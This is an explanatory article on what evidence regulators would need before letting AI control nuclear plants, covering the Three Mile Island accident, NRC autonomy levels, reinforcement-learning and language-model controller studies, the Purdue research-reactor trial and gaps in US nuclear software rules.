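# Certifying AI Controllers for Nuclear Plants and Other Safety-Critical Processes: What Testing Would Be Required

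## What would it mean for an AI to run a nuclear plant?

A nuclear power plant makes electricity by using the heat of fission to boil water. Automatic equipment and a control-room crew share the work of running it. An AI controller is a system trained on data or simulation that would take over some of that work, choosing the actions that run the plant with or without a person approving them. Nuclear engineers have researched AI for several decades, from hand-written rules to trained networks, but *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), from the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency, still describes gaps between that research and operational use. Some current products do not control the plant. One that the company Atomic Canyon and industry groups announced in August 2026 helps plant staff search documents, according to Axios'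 *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). But Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site, plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, as POWER reported in *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* in February 2026.

### Running a reactor

The most common type of power reactor, the pressurised water reactor, has two loops of water that never mix. In the primary loop, pumps drive water through the reactor core, where it picks up heat, and then through the tubes of a steam generator. Water from the secondary loop, called feedwater, surrounds those tubes and boils. The steam turns a turbine, condenses, and returns to the steam generator as feedwater. The plant also has about a hundred support systems, according to the *Reactor Concepts Manual*, a training text of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

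Running the plant means holding four quantities where they should be:

- **Power** depends on the rate of fission. The crew or the automatic equipment changes it with control rods, which absorb neutrons, and with boron dissolved in the water, which does the same more slowly.
- **Temperature** depends on the balance between the heat the core produces and the heat the steam generators carry away.
- **Pressure** keeps the very hot primary water from boiling in the core. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of steam, sets it. Electric heaters in the tank make more steam and raise the pressure; a spray of cooler water condenses steam and lowers it.
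- **Coolant level** shows whether there is enough water to cover the fuel. The crew normally judges this from the water level in the pressurizer.

A change in one of these affects the others. If the primary water warms up, it expands into the pressurizer and compresses the steam there, so level and pressure both rise even though nobody has added water. The pressurizer level is therefore only an indirect sign of how much water is in the reactor, and it misled operators during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

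Many industrial machines are safe once they are switched off, but a nuclear reactor must still be cooled. When the control rods drop into the core, fission stops almost at once, but the radioactive material it produced keeps decaying and giving off heat, at first about 6 percent of the heat at full power. For a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts. This decay heat falls over hours and days, and until it has fallen far enough, water must keep carrying it away or the fuel will overheat and eventually melt. So an AI controller that shut the reactor down in every uncertain situation would still leave someone or something with the task of cooling the core.

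### Who acts when the feedwater stops

The control system is the equipment that keeps the plant at its intended operating state. For instance, as pressure rises, it gradually opens the pressurizer's spray valves, which the NRC says is meant to limit the rise before the relief valves have to open. The protection system is separate equipment that shuts the plant down, or starts safety equipment, when a measurement crosses a limit. Both systems can act on the same quantity. The pressure-control chapter of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* also lists, as protection signals, a reactor trip (an automatic shutdown) on high pressure and another on low pressure.

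The crew does most of the remaining work. In normal operation it starts the plant, changes its power, runs tests and watches the instruments. In the startup sequence in the NRC's chapter on plant operations, the crew starts the coolant pumps, brings the water to temperature, begins the chain reaction, starts a feedwater pump, connects the generator to the grid and, as the last step, puts the steam generator's level control into automatic. So conventional control systems already have a limited range, and people handle the plant outside it. In a disturbance the crew checks that the automatic equipment has worked and looks for the cause. In an emergency it chooses how to keep the core cool, closes off leaks and alerts the authorities outside the plant.

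A loss of feedwater involves all three. The best-known case began at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the main feedwater pumps stopped while the plant was running at 97 percent power.

| Time after the pumps stopped | What happened | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The turbine and generator shut down | Protection system |
| Before 8 seconds | A relief valve on the pressurizer opened to lower the pressure | Control system |
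| 8 seconds | The control rods dropped and fission stopped | Protection system |
| 14 seconds | An operator saw that emergency feedwater pumps had started, and missed two lights showing closed valves in their lines | Crew |
| 2 minutes | Two injection pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute to the primary loop | Protection system |
| About 4½ minutes | An operator stopped one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute | Crew |
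| 8 minutes | An operator opened the closed emergency feedwater valves | Crew |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew closed a backup valve and stopped the leak | Crew |

The leak was through the relief valve, which should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped, but stuck open. According to the NRC's accident summary, the instruments indicated to the staff that the valve was closed. The light on the panel showed only that the electric power holding it open had gone off. Meanwhile, the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had been trained to read a high level as plenty of water and to avoid filling the system completely, so they throttled the injection pumps. But the water was boiling in the core, and the steam was pushing the level up. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and much of the core was left uncovered and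 badly overheated. If the valve had closed, or the crew had left the injection pumps running, the incident would have been only a minor problem for the owners.

An AI could take any of these jobs, and the accident shows how different they are. In place of the control system, it would have operated the relief valve and the feedwater flow, which is fast, repetitive work backed up by the protection system. Opening the relief valve was the right decision and wasn't the deciding factor in the accident. In place of the crew, the AI would have had to rely on the same false indication and the same rising level. The operators later said they had never met that combination in the plant or in simulator training, so an AI trained on records of the same plant and simulator would presumably have had no examples of it either. It would also have had the crew's authority to turn down the injection pumps,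 unless that authority had been withheld beforehand. Putting an AI inside the protection system is the hardest option to defend, because that system is the backup when the control system or the crew goes wrong.

### Written rules, learned policies and general-purpose models

Conventional automation follows rules that an engineer wrote down. A protection rule can be as short as "if pressure falls below this value, trip the reactor". A common rule for continuous control is

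u(t) = K₁·e(t) + K₂·∫e(t) dt

where e is the gap between the desired and the measured value, u is the command to the valve, and K₁ and K₂ are two numbers that an engineer picks. The first term responds to the present gap and the second to a gap that persists. Anyone with the equation can work out what the valve will do.

A learned policy is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps plant measurements to control actions: u = π(x; θ), where x is the list of measurements and θ is the network's weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network imitates recorded actions closely enough or earns a high score in a simulated plant. Even a small network, with ten input measurements, two layers of 64 units and one output command, has 4,929 weights, and no single weight means anything to an engineer in the way that K₁ does. The NRC also distinguishes automation, which acts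 on pre-defined rules, from autonomous systems, in which, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does.

A general-purpose model, such as a language model, is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted or instructed to do a particular job. As an operator, it would take in instrument readings, alarms and written procedures and produce the next step, perhaps as text that other software turns into a command. A learned policy for feedwater has a fixed set of inputs and can only move the feedwater valve, whereas a general-purpose model can take instructions in ordinary language and produce any action the surrounding software will carry out. This breadth suits the crew's varied work, but it also leaves far more behaviour to examine.

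Regulators usually check safety software against a written specification. The developer lists what the software must do, and a reviewer traces each requirement to the part of the design that meets it and to a test that confirms it. Reactor operators can even memorise their plant's logic circuits and notice when one malfunctions. A reviewer can't trace requirements this way in a trained network, because no identifiable part of it corresponds to "do not overfill the steam generator". The developer specified a goal and a training method, and the resulting rule exists only as weights. Most of a general-purpose model's training had nothing to do with power plants.

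The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States jointly discussed these difficulties in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They wrote that no method then existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. They added that if a system keeps learning in service, earlier test results can quickly become obsolete. The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and its claims cover a very wide range of technology. A small network with its weights frozen after training gives the same output for the same input every time, and is much easier to assess than a language model. The objection about complexity therefore applies more strongly to language models, though the objection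 about traceability applies to both.

### Grading by autonomy and by consequence

The NRC's May 2023 strategic plan, NUREG-2261 (Dennis, Lalain et al.), sorts possible uses of AI into levels by how much the machine decides.

| Level | Who decides | Use in a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional systems | None |
| 1: Insight | A person, with assistance from the machine | Optimisation, guidance or business processes that would not affect safety, security or control |
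| 2: Collaboration | A person, with recommendations from the machine | Recommendations that could affect safety, security or control; a person vets them and carries them out |
| 3: Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Decisions and operations that could affect safety, security or control |
| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine | Operation, control and adaptation without reliance on human intervention or oversight |

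The NRC calls these levels notional and says only that higher ones may need greater scrutiny. Its more recent plan, from September 2025, describes the agency's own use of AI, and FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that another is due for 2027 onwards. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, though the technologies are the same.

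One weakness of the ladder is that it combines autonomy and safety significance in a single scale. At Level 1, a person decides and nothing important is at stake, while everything from Level 2 upwards could affect safety. An AI that ran a harmless auxiliary system entirely by itself would not clearly fit any level. The three-country paper by the Canadian, British and American regulators (the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC) puts autonomy on one axis and the significance of a failure on the other, which gives four regions.

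| | A person decides, with AI support | AI decides, with supervision or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure has little or no effect on safety or security** | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: for example, AI that helps design or maintain safety systems | Region 4: for example, AI-optimised control and protection algorithms |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in whether anyone can check the AI's output before it takes effect. In Region 3 there is time to check, but the check must be robust because a missed error could remain unnoticed in a safety system. In Region 4 a person might be able to check the output in principle but not within a reasonable time, so either the AI must work properly or a more robust system must catch its failures.

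The time an operator has to check an AI's advice matters more here than whether the AI is formally an adviser or a controller. Suppose an AI at Three Mile Island had only made recommendations, and had advised cutting back the injection pumps at four and a half minutes, with over a hundred alarms going. That is Level 2 on the NRC's scale. But an operator with seconds to agree, and no independent way of telling whether the advice was right, could hardly have checked it, so for practical purposes the AI would have been in Region 4. The three regulators raise the related concern that people may come to trust a system because it usually works, and stop being an effective backup to it.

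Placing a use on the other axis also takes some care. The regulators give the example of an AI that studies maintenance records for a plant's turbine and recommends doing less maintenance. The AI doesn't act on the reactor, but if its advice leads to more false turbine trips, each may also trip the reactor and call on the safety systems when nothing was wrong. The regulators' chart is a way to decide which uses to examine more closely, and it doesn't quantify these risks.

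### Terms for the evidence

A regulator would look at both verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, for example that a feedwater controller responds within the stated time and never commands the valve past its stops. Validation checks that the system does what the plant needs, so a system that faithfully implements a bad specification will fail it. The operators who throttled the injection pumps were largely following their training, which was wrong for the situation. An AI could repeat that failure of validation while passing every verification test.

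The operating envelope is the stated range of plant conditions in which an AI controller is permitted to act. A feedwater controller's envelope might run from half power to full power with all the main pumps working. Such a limit makes the evidence much easier to gather, but the AI has to hand over to something else whenever the plant leaves the envelope. At Three Mile Island, that would have happened as soon as the pumps stopped, when the plant was changing fastest.

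Defence in depth is the practice of stacking several independent safeguards so that, in the three regulators' words, "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". Reactor trip, emergency feedwater and injection pumps are separate layers, but a controller that can switch off the injection pumps weakens their independence, because its own mistake could disable the layer meant to correct it. Human crews have always had the same power, and the crew at Three Mile Island used it in 1979.

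A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use is the most important part of this definition for AI, because a learned policy or a language model can't sensibly be called safe or unsafe in general. A regulator has to decide which evidence would justify which degree of control. Giving an AI authority over the injection pumps in the fifth minute of an accident would require far more evidence than letting it advise an operator who has an hour to consider a feedwater setting. It isn't yet clear that anyone knows how to produce the evidence for such authority.

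## What have AI controllers been shown to do so far?

US nuclear plants already use AI, mostly for paperwork. Suppliers offered AI tools to almost all of the country's 94 power reactors in 2026, and most of the plants accepted, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of an October 2026 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Atomic Canyon downloaded 53 million pages of public NRC documents for its search assistant and tried it at plants run by Constellation Energy. Another supplier, Nuclearn, has more than 65 US partners. Its software helps staff prepare government filings or find out how a plant solved a similar problem before. PG&E, which owns Diablo Canyon in California, wants AI search to cut document searches there from hours to seconds, Communications of the ACM reported.

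The US Department of Energy (DOE) has also tried using AI for licensing. In a test covered by FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, a team used it to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that DOE says normally takes people four to six weeks. Reviewers have time to check such a document for errors.

People in the industry disagree about whether AI will go further. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, because of regulation and risk. A researcher quoted in Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025) said the industry was not going to let AI "take control" of reactors. DOE is more ambitious. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes a December 2025 presentation by a DOE scientist,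 who set out a future where AI shapes nuclear energy and is powered by it. The evidence for AI as a controller comes from simulators, one small research reactor and the chemical industry.

### Learning by trial and error

Much of the recent research uses reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step t, the policy receives the state of a simulated plant, such as its power and temperatures, and produces an action aₜ, such as a rod movement. The simulator works out what happens next, and a formula that the developers have written gives the result a score, called the reward. For a reactor that has to match a changing demand for electricity, a simple reward would be

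rₜ = −|Pₜ − Dₜ| − c·|aₜ|

where P is the reactor's power, D is the demanded power and c is a small number that discourages needless movement. The training program then adjusts the policy's weights θ to raise the expected total

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one.

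Early in training, the actions are close to random. The program makes the actions that led to higher totals more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of simulated runs. Developers use a simulator because a policy that is still learning often drives the plant into states that nobody would allow in a real one. After training, they can freeze the weights and connect the policy to a real machine, as fusion researchers have done.

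The reward partly serves as a written specification, and designers can easily leave a requirement out of it. The formula above has no term for fuel temperature, so a policy trained on it would learn to avoid overheating the fuel only when overheating also moved the power away from its target.

Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a simulated microreactor, a very small reactor that could power a remote site. The task was load following, which means changing the reactor's output to match demand. The design, called Holos-Quad, has eight rotating drums around the core in place of control rods, and turning their neutron-absorbing material towards or away from the core changes the power. The team compared three controllers:

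- a single policy that turned all eight drums
- several policies that worked together
- a conventional PID controller, which follows the two-term rule from the previous section plus a third term for how fast the gap is changing

The group of policies performed better in the tests, according to Nuclear News' *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* (2025), and the University of Michigan (2025) says this approach also trains more efficiently than earlier ones.

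It isn't obvious how much it means to beat a PID controller, because the margin depends partly on how well somebody tuned it. According to EEPower's article on the study, PID control is simple, stable and well understood, but it needs careful tuning and copes less well with complex or uncertain conditions. A plant owner might reasonably accept slightly worse tracking from a control rule that an engineer can read. The researchers said their model would need extensive validation in more complex and realistic conditions before commercial use.

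Reinforcement learning can also direct a reactor's overall operation, one level above control of the drums or rods. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a supervisory controller for a proposed reactor cooled by molten salt. It controls the reactor's power output and manages pump maintenance, so it balances current electricity production against equipment wear. The framework relies on a simplified model of the reactor, which makes training practical but leaves out some of the physics.

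### A language model that moves simulated control rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning for reactors needs a great deal of interaction with an environment, is sensitive to how developers write the reward, and produces policies that are hard to transfer between reactor designs. They trained a small language model on worked examples instead.

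The examples came from KOMODO, an open-source simulator of pressurised water reactors. Each one was a string of eight numbers: the starting power, the target power, and six settings for where, when and how fast two banks of control rods should move. The team made sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They trained a language model with 360 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, in two phases. The first phase used only the six rod settings, to teach the model what a valid command looks like. The second added the two power values, to teach it which command goes with which change in power. A version that skipped the first phase almost never succeeded, and its average error was above 100 percent.

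To test a trained model, the team asked it for a command, ran that command unmodified in KOMODO, and compared the final power with the target. They did this 2,000 times for each training set size, with power changes of up to 50 percent. The main criterion was a final power within 5 percent of the target.

More data made the model much more accurate. It got within 1 percent of the target in 6.0 percent of runs with 1,000 examples and in 92.0 percent with 100,000, while the average error fell from 10.05 percent to 0.61 percent. On the main criterion, the best model succeeded in 97.4 percent of 2,000 runs. About 52 runs missed, none by more than 10 percent. After the same two-phase training on a second, simpler simulator, the model succeeded more than 94 percent of the time.

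These are good results on a narrow task. Lee and colleagues call their test "closed-loop", which in control engineering normally means that a controller measures the effect of its action and adjusts accordingly. Here the model issued one command per run and could not respond to what happened next. The score also depended only on the final power, so a run that overshot badly and then settled would count as a success. Nothing in the test could override the model. Lee and colleagues state these limits fairly. They say their results don't yet cover abnormal operation, sensor faults or estimates of the model's own uncertainty, and they propose the model as one component inside a larger system of checks.

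Lee and colleagues claim that the model found a safer strategy by itself. Only 30 percent of the training examples moved the second rod bank alone, but about 76 percent of the model's commands did. They take this as evidence that the model was optimising for reliability and not just imitating its examples. The starting positions could also explain the difference, and they acknowledge that these influenced the result. Every run started with the first bank at position 180, the end of its range, and the second at position 100, with room to move both ways. Tests with varied starting positions would help to separate the two explanations, and a real controller would have to cope with such variation anyway.

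### What Prometheus has claimed

In August 2026 DOE selected Prometheus, the autonomous-reactor project at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), for an award of $60 million over three years, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The award depends on Congress appropriating the money and on a negotiation that had not yet taken place. The project has 32 partners and says it has raised more than $200 million in cost sharing from industry. Its main technical platform will be the Xe-100, a small reactor design from X-energy.

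The project lists four achievements so far:

- the first digital twin of an operating reactor
- a demonstration that AI could control a simulated small reactor
- engineering analysis that takes hours where it used to take days
- AI-designed hardware installed in a working test reactor

Only the second is about control. Nuclear Engineering International doesn't name the simulated reactor or the type of AI, give a measure of success, or cite a published study. The claim is plausible, since the Michigan team and Lee and colleagues have done similar things, but a regulator couldn't use it as evidence in this form.

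A digital twin is a computer model that is updated with live data to match the real machine. Prometheus probably means the one that INL and Idaho State University had built by mid-2023 for the university's small reactor. According to POWER, that twin passed reactor data through machine-learning models. Such a twin can show what a reactor is doing and predict what it will do next without controlling it.

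The project's descriptions of its goal also differ. POWER reported that in testimony to the House of Representatives in January 2026, INL's director, John Wagner, described a reactor that AI would operate "with minimal human intervention". In February, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) wrote of "human-in-the-loop workflows", in which people remain part of the process. A regulator would need to know which the project means, because it also aims to halve the number of operating staff, leaving fewer people in the control room to take over when the AI goes wrong.

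### The research reactor at Purdue

A learned policy has adjusted the power of a real reactor, PUR-1, though only slightly and with a rod researchers had added for experiments. PUR-1 is a low-power teaching and research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. It has three control rods, and its pool water circulates without pumps. Its instruments and controls are fully digital, which makes it easy to connect to a computer model, and it was the first US reactor the NRC licensed to run that way.

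Earlier AI work at PUR-1 was further from controlling the reactor. Purdue University's *Engineers develop faster, more accurate AI algorithm for improving nuclear reactor performance* describes a study in which researchers from Purdue and Argonne National Laboratory tested a learning algorithm on the reactor's digital twin, which let them work with real-time data without affecting the reactor.

In July 2026 the work moved on to control, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). A team from INL, Purdue and the University of Illinois first adjusted PUR-1's power remotely with an automatic digital control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model to it. Computers in Idaho, linked to the reactor through a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia, calculated the control-rod movements. The system evened out small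 fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone at the reactor having to move a rod by hand.

The part that moved, which INL calls an "auxiliary control rod", is almost certainly the device that Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) describe in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*. It is a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium arm, which a motor moves in the reactor pool. Moving it displaces water and slightly changes the number of neutrons in the core. The device belongs to a separate test rig with its own controller. Data from the reactor's control system leave through a one-way link, and commands from the digital twin go only to the test rig. If INL used this arrangement, the AI couldn't have moved the three real control rods. INL also says the reactor's own safety controls could override the AI throughout.

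This was a sensible way to begin, and it is stronger evidence than a simulation because the neutrons, instruments and delays were real. But INL didn't say how long the AI was in control or how large the remaining fluctuations were. It also didn't compare the learned policy with the earlier plain control loop, so we can't tell whether learning improved anything. Nor did its announcement mention any deliberate faults, such as a failed sensor or a broken connection to Idaho. Theos and colleagues have studied lost data with two other controllers, a PID controller and one that forecasts the effect of each possible move and picks the best within set limits. They list reinforcement learning as an option for the same rod but give no performance figures for it.

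Their paper gives more detail about the twin's predictions, which the team compared with measurements from PUR-1 while its operators took it from zero to 10 percent power, then to 65 percent and back to zero, and repeated the cycle. The twin's estimate of the power differed from the measured power by 9.2 percent on average. The team attributed this mainly to possible errors in calibrating the effect of each control rod, and to errors that passed from one part of the model to the next. An AI that used the twin could correct itself against the reactor's instruments, so it would not necessarily miss its target power by 9.2 percent. The error matters more when an operator uses the twin to predict the effect of a rod movement before making it, which is the use the team demonstrated.

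Using a real machine also caused problems that a simulator might not have included. Position readings for the auxiliary rod were noisy, and the ultrasonic sensor sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects, so the team had to filter the signal and move the sensor. They also concluded that checking a model once, before use, is not enough, because a model trained on old or simulated data becomes unreliable when the reactor moves outside the conditions in those data.

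Purdue has a more elaborate design for handing over some decisions, a "semi-autonomous" system that the reactor's associate director described in slides from March 2026 (Chatzidakis, 2026). One model identifies what the reactor is doing, such as starting up or running at constant power. Fixed rules limit which actions the system may consider, and another model forecasts the result of each. The system discards any action forecast to break a safety limit, then takes the one with the best-scoring forecast from the rest. The fixed rules work somewhat like a runtime guard, a simpler and separately verified mechanism that replaces a controller's unsafe actions. But a wrong forecast could let an unsafe action through, and the forecasts come from a learned model too.

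### A distillation column in Japan

In early 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller ran a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days, according to the Japanese control-equipment maker Yokogawa. The column separates a mixture of liquids by their boiling points. The controller had to keep the product's quality and the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and it adjusted valves that staff had previously set by hand. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023.

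The account comes from the companies involved, which had an interest in the result. Still, an owner that keeps using a controller after the trial is putting its own production at risk. Nothing comparable has happened at a nuclear plant. The staff could also go back to adjusting the valves themselves, a fallback they knew well. Operators can usually make a column safer by cutting off its heat, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

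### Competence and rare failures

It seems that a learned policy can hold a process steady or move it to a new level under ordinary conditions. Conventional controllers already do much of this, and the accidents that worry regulators begin under abnormal conditions.

Short trials will usually miss such conditions. If a disturbance happens at random at a plant once a year on average, the chance that it occurs during a 35-day trial is about 9 percent. Disturbances that lead to serious accidents are much rarer and often involve several faults at once, as at Three Mile Island.

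Simulators allow many more trials, but even a large number can miss dangerous behavior. If a policy chose a dangerous action in one situation out of every 10,000, 2,000 randomly chosen tests would have an 82 percent chance of missing it. If it did so only when a sensor had failed, no number of tests with working sensors would reveal it. Lee and colleagues' 2,000 runs all used the same starting rod positions and a plant in normal condition, so more runs like these would measure ordinary performance more precisely but would not show how the controller responds to faults.

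Reinforcement learning also gives little weight to rare accidents, because it maximises an average. If an accident occurs in one training run out of a million and carries a 1,000-point penalty, it lowers the expected total by only 0.001 points, so a tiny improvement in everyday tracking could outweigh it. Developers can raise the penalty or make accidents more common in training, but then they have to decide in advance which accidents to include.

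The safeguards that made the Purdue experiment acceptable also limit what it can show. The auxiliary rod could change the reactor's power only slightly, so a bad command would probably have done little harm. Good behaviour with that rod is weak evidence that a policy would be safe if it could withdraw the main control rods or turn off an injection pump.

Records of real faults would help, but few exist. Chatzidakis notes that a shortage of abnormal data can limit how well an AI detects cyberattacks. Engineers can simulate more abnormal cases, but only the ones they think of, and the results are only as good as the simulator's physics, which few people have been able to check under those conditions.

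## What do existing rules and standards ask for?

Nuclear regulators approve control software mainly on evidence of how engineers specified, built and checked it. A good operating record, like that of the distillation controller in Japan, supports this evidence but can't replace it. A learned policy can meet more of the existing requirements than one might expect, but it fails an important requirement that engineers be able to connect each part of the software to the reason it is there.

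### From classification to traceability

The amount of evidence depends on what the software does. US regulations class equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it to shut the reactor down, to keep the coolant in, or to prevent or limit a serious release of radioactive material. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose standards many other countries follow, sorts functions into categories A, B and C, with A the most important. Four standards cover most of the ground:

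- IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, sets criteria for a whole safety system, and NRC regulations incorporate it.
- IEEE 7-4.3.2 adds criteria for computers inside such a system.
- IEC 61513 covers a plant's instruments and controls together, from the first requirements through to operation.
- IEC 60880 covers software for category A functions, such as tripping the reactor.

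An AI that controlled feedwater in normal operation would usually fall outside the safety-related class in a US plant, so most of IEEE 603 wouldn't apply to it. The plant's owner would mainly have to show that the accident analysis still holds if the AI fails, and that the failure can't stop the protection system from working. This kind of role is the easiest place to introduce a learned policy, but the existing accident analysis may not cover every way it could fail. Analysts often consider the failure of one conventional controller at a time, while a single AI that ran the feedwater, the control rods and the pressurizer could get all three wrong at once.

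A learned policy inside the safety system would have to meet the full set of requirements. An example would be a small frozen network with 4,929 weights that decides when to start the emergency feedwater pumps.

Independence would be fairly easy to show. IEEE 603 requires that a fault in one redundant channel can't disable another, and that ordinary control equipment can't interfere with the safety system. This depends on the wiring, power supplies and data links, and hardly at all on what the software computes. The one-way data link at Purdue's reactor is the sort of arrangement that a reviewer would look for. (Identical networks in every channel would share the same mistakes, but so would identical copies of a conventional program.)

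Predictable timing is also easy to achieve. This network performs the same few thousand multiplications on every run and needs a fixed amount of memory, so an engineer can calculate its longest response time more easily than that of a lot of conventional software.

Quality assurance takes more work. The NRC's main quality rule, Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, has 18 criteria, including design control, purchased items, tests and records. For a learned policy, the design record would have to include the training data, the simulator version, the reward formula, the training program and the final weights. A careful developer could keep such a record. The training program is harder, because it is usually a large commercial or open-source library that wasn't written to nuclear standards. IEEE 7-4.3.2 allows a developer to use such a tool if later checks would catch its errors. A reviewer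 can check a compiler, which turns an engineer's program into machine code, by comparing its output with the original program, but there is no original to compare a trained network with.

Developers of critical software often report coverage, the share of the program's lines and branches that their tests have run. In a conventional program, a line that no test has run may hide a fault. A reviewer would learn very little from full coverage of a neural network's code, because that code is a few loops of multiplication and addition. A handful of tests can run every line while trying almost none of the situations the network will meet.

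Traceability is the requirement that a learned policy can't meet in its usual form. In conventional software, a developer might write the requirement "Start the emergency pumps if the steam generator level stays below 20 percent for three seconds." A reviewer can trace it to a comparison and a timer in the design, then to the lines of code, then to tests on both sides of the limit. The reviewer can also start from any line of code and look for the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement shouldn't be there. In a learned policy's neural network, every weight may affect the decision to start the pumps, and no weight serves only that requirement.

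There are a few partial ways around this. The developer could trace the requirement to the training data or to a penalty in the reward, but a penalty for starting the pumps late only makes late starts less likely, without implementing the rule. A better method is to state the requirement as a relation between inputs and outputs and check the trained network against it. For a small network, it may be possible to prove such a relation. The designer could also put the 20 percent rule into ordinary code that overrides the network, and that code would be traceable in the normal way. All of these methods start from the requirement, and none lets a reviewer start from the software and show that it does nothing beyond its requirements.

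### The NRC's check of its own rules

In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules were adequate for AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, reviewed the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. The institute's October 2024 report found the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas where more guidance might help, according to the NRC's page on its preparations for AI. The report has since informed the agency's AI programme, as Nuclear Engineering International noted.

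Those areas are fairly important ones for control. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that 71 guides had potential gaps, which is up to about one in seven. They fall into eight categories, and at least five bear on an AI that runs a plant:

- manual actions that a guide implies without stating, so that it's unclear what applies when a machine takes them
- programmes of preoperational and initial testing that may omit AI
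- conditions for people to live and work in the control room, when the plant runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications

The others are special computations, support for radiation safety, and a mixed group that includes training and human factors.

Before a new plant goes into service, its owner runs a long programme of preoperational tests on pumps, valves, instruments and controls. If the programme doesn't mention the AI, the feedwater valve, level sensor and computer could all pass their tests without anyone having tested how the learned policy uses them across its operating envelope. Adding the AI to the programme wouldn't be enough, because many of the conditions the policy has to handle can't occur until the reactor is producing heat, and nobody would create the worst of them on purpose.

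The institute made six recommendations. Four were for new guidance on data quality, systematic testing for rare events, fail-safe design and fault detection in safety systems, and testing an AI's computations and predictions. The other two were to study the work of other federal agencies and to run a pilot programme on an AI technology that the industry is likely to use. An NRC working group then considered nine ways of producing guidance. It preferred options such as a staff handbook or a general AI guide, and ranked four lowest: revising the guides one at a time, relying on industry AI standards, doing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking. Dennis notes that existing AI standards from professional societies don't readily address the gaps. The NRC was still discussing regulatory and technical considerations for AI at a public workshop in September 2026.

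The reviewers were asking whether the rules allow for AI, so "generally sufficient" means only that they generally do. A regulation that requires a reliable safety system allows a learned policy, a conventional program or a row of relays, but it doesn't specify how the applicant should demonstrate that a learned policy is reliable. Dennis concedes something close to this, writing that without guidance it is "difficult for both applicant and evaluator to assess completeness".

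### Reactors that don't need an operator

The NRC's proposal for microreactors instead limits the harm that a reactor could do, and then requires much less evidence about the person or system that runs it. *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published on 1 May, would add Part 57 to the agency's regulations. An executive order of May 2025 gives the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final rule. The rule was still a proposal in October 2026, so the details could change.

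A reactor would have to meet two entry criteria. It could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, whereas the large plants that the NRC studied hold roughly 70 to 150. And in a serious accident, the dose to the most exposed member of the public would have to be less than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), roughly the dose from a CT scan of the abdomen. The calculation assumes that a safety-related component fails and that nobody outside the site takes shelter or leaves. The design would also need certain safety features, such as power that falls by itself as the temperature rises and passive systems that remove decay heat. These features would deal with much of the cooling problem that makes a large reactor dangerous after shutdown.

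Applicants could calculate the dose in either of two ways. With a "maximum hypothetical accident", they assume a severe release whether or not anyone can describe how it would happen. If that release is at least as severe as any the AI's commands could cause, the applicant can meet the 1 rem limit with no evidence about the AI. With a "maximum credible accident", they can leave out physically unrealistic events, but they would then have to decide which of the AI's possible commands are credible. It is hard to see how they would do that for a learned policy.

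The proposal then divides plants by whether someone must act to keep the dose below 1 rem. Plants where someone must act are operator-dependent, and the NRC would license each of their operators individually. The other plants are operator-independent, and the people who run them would work under a general licence, which requires no individual application. The plant's owner would train and examine these people under a programme that the NRC oversees.

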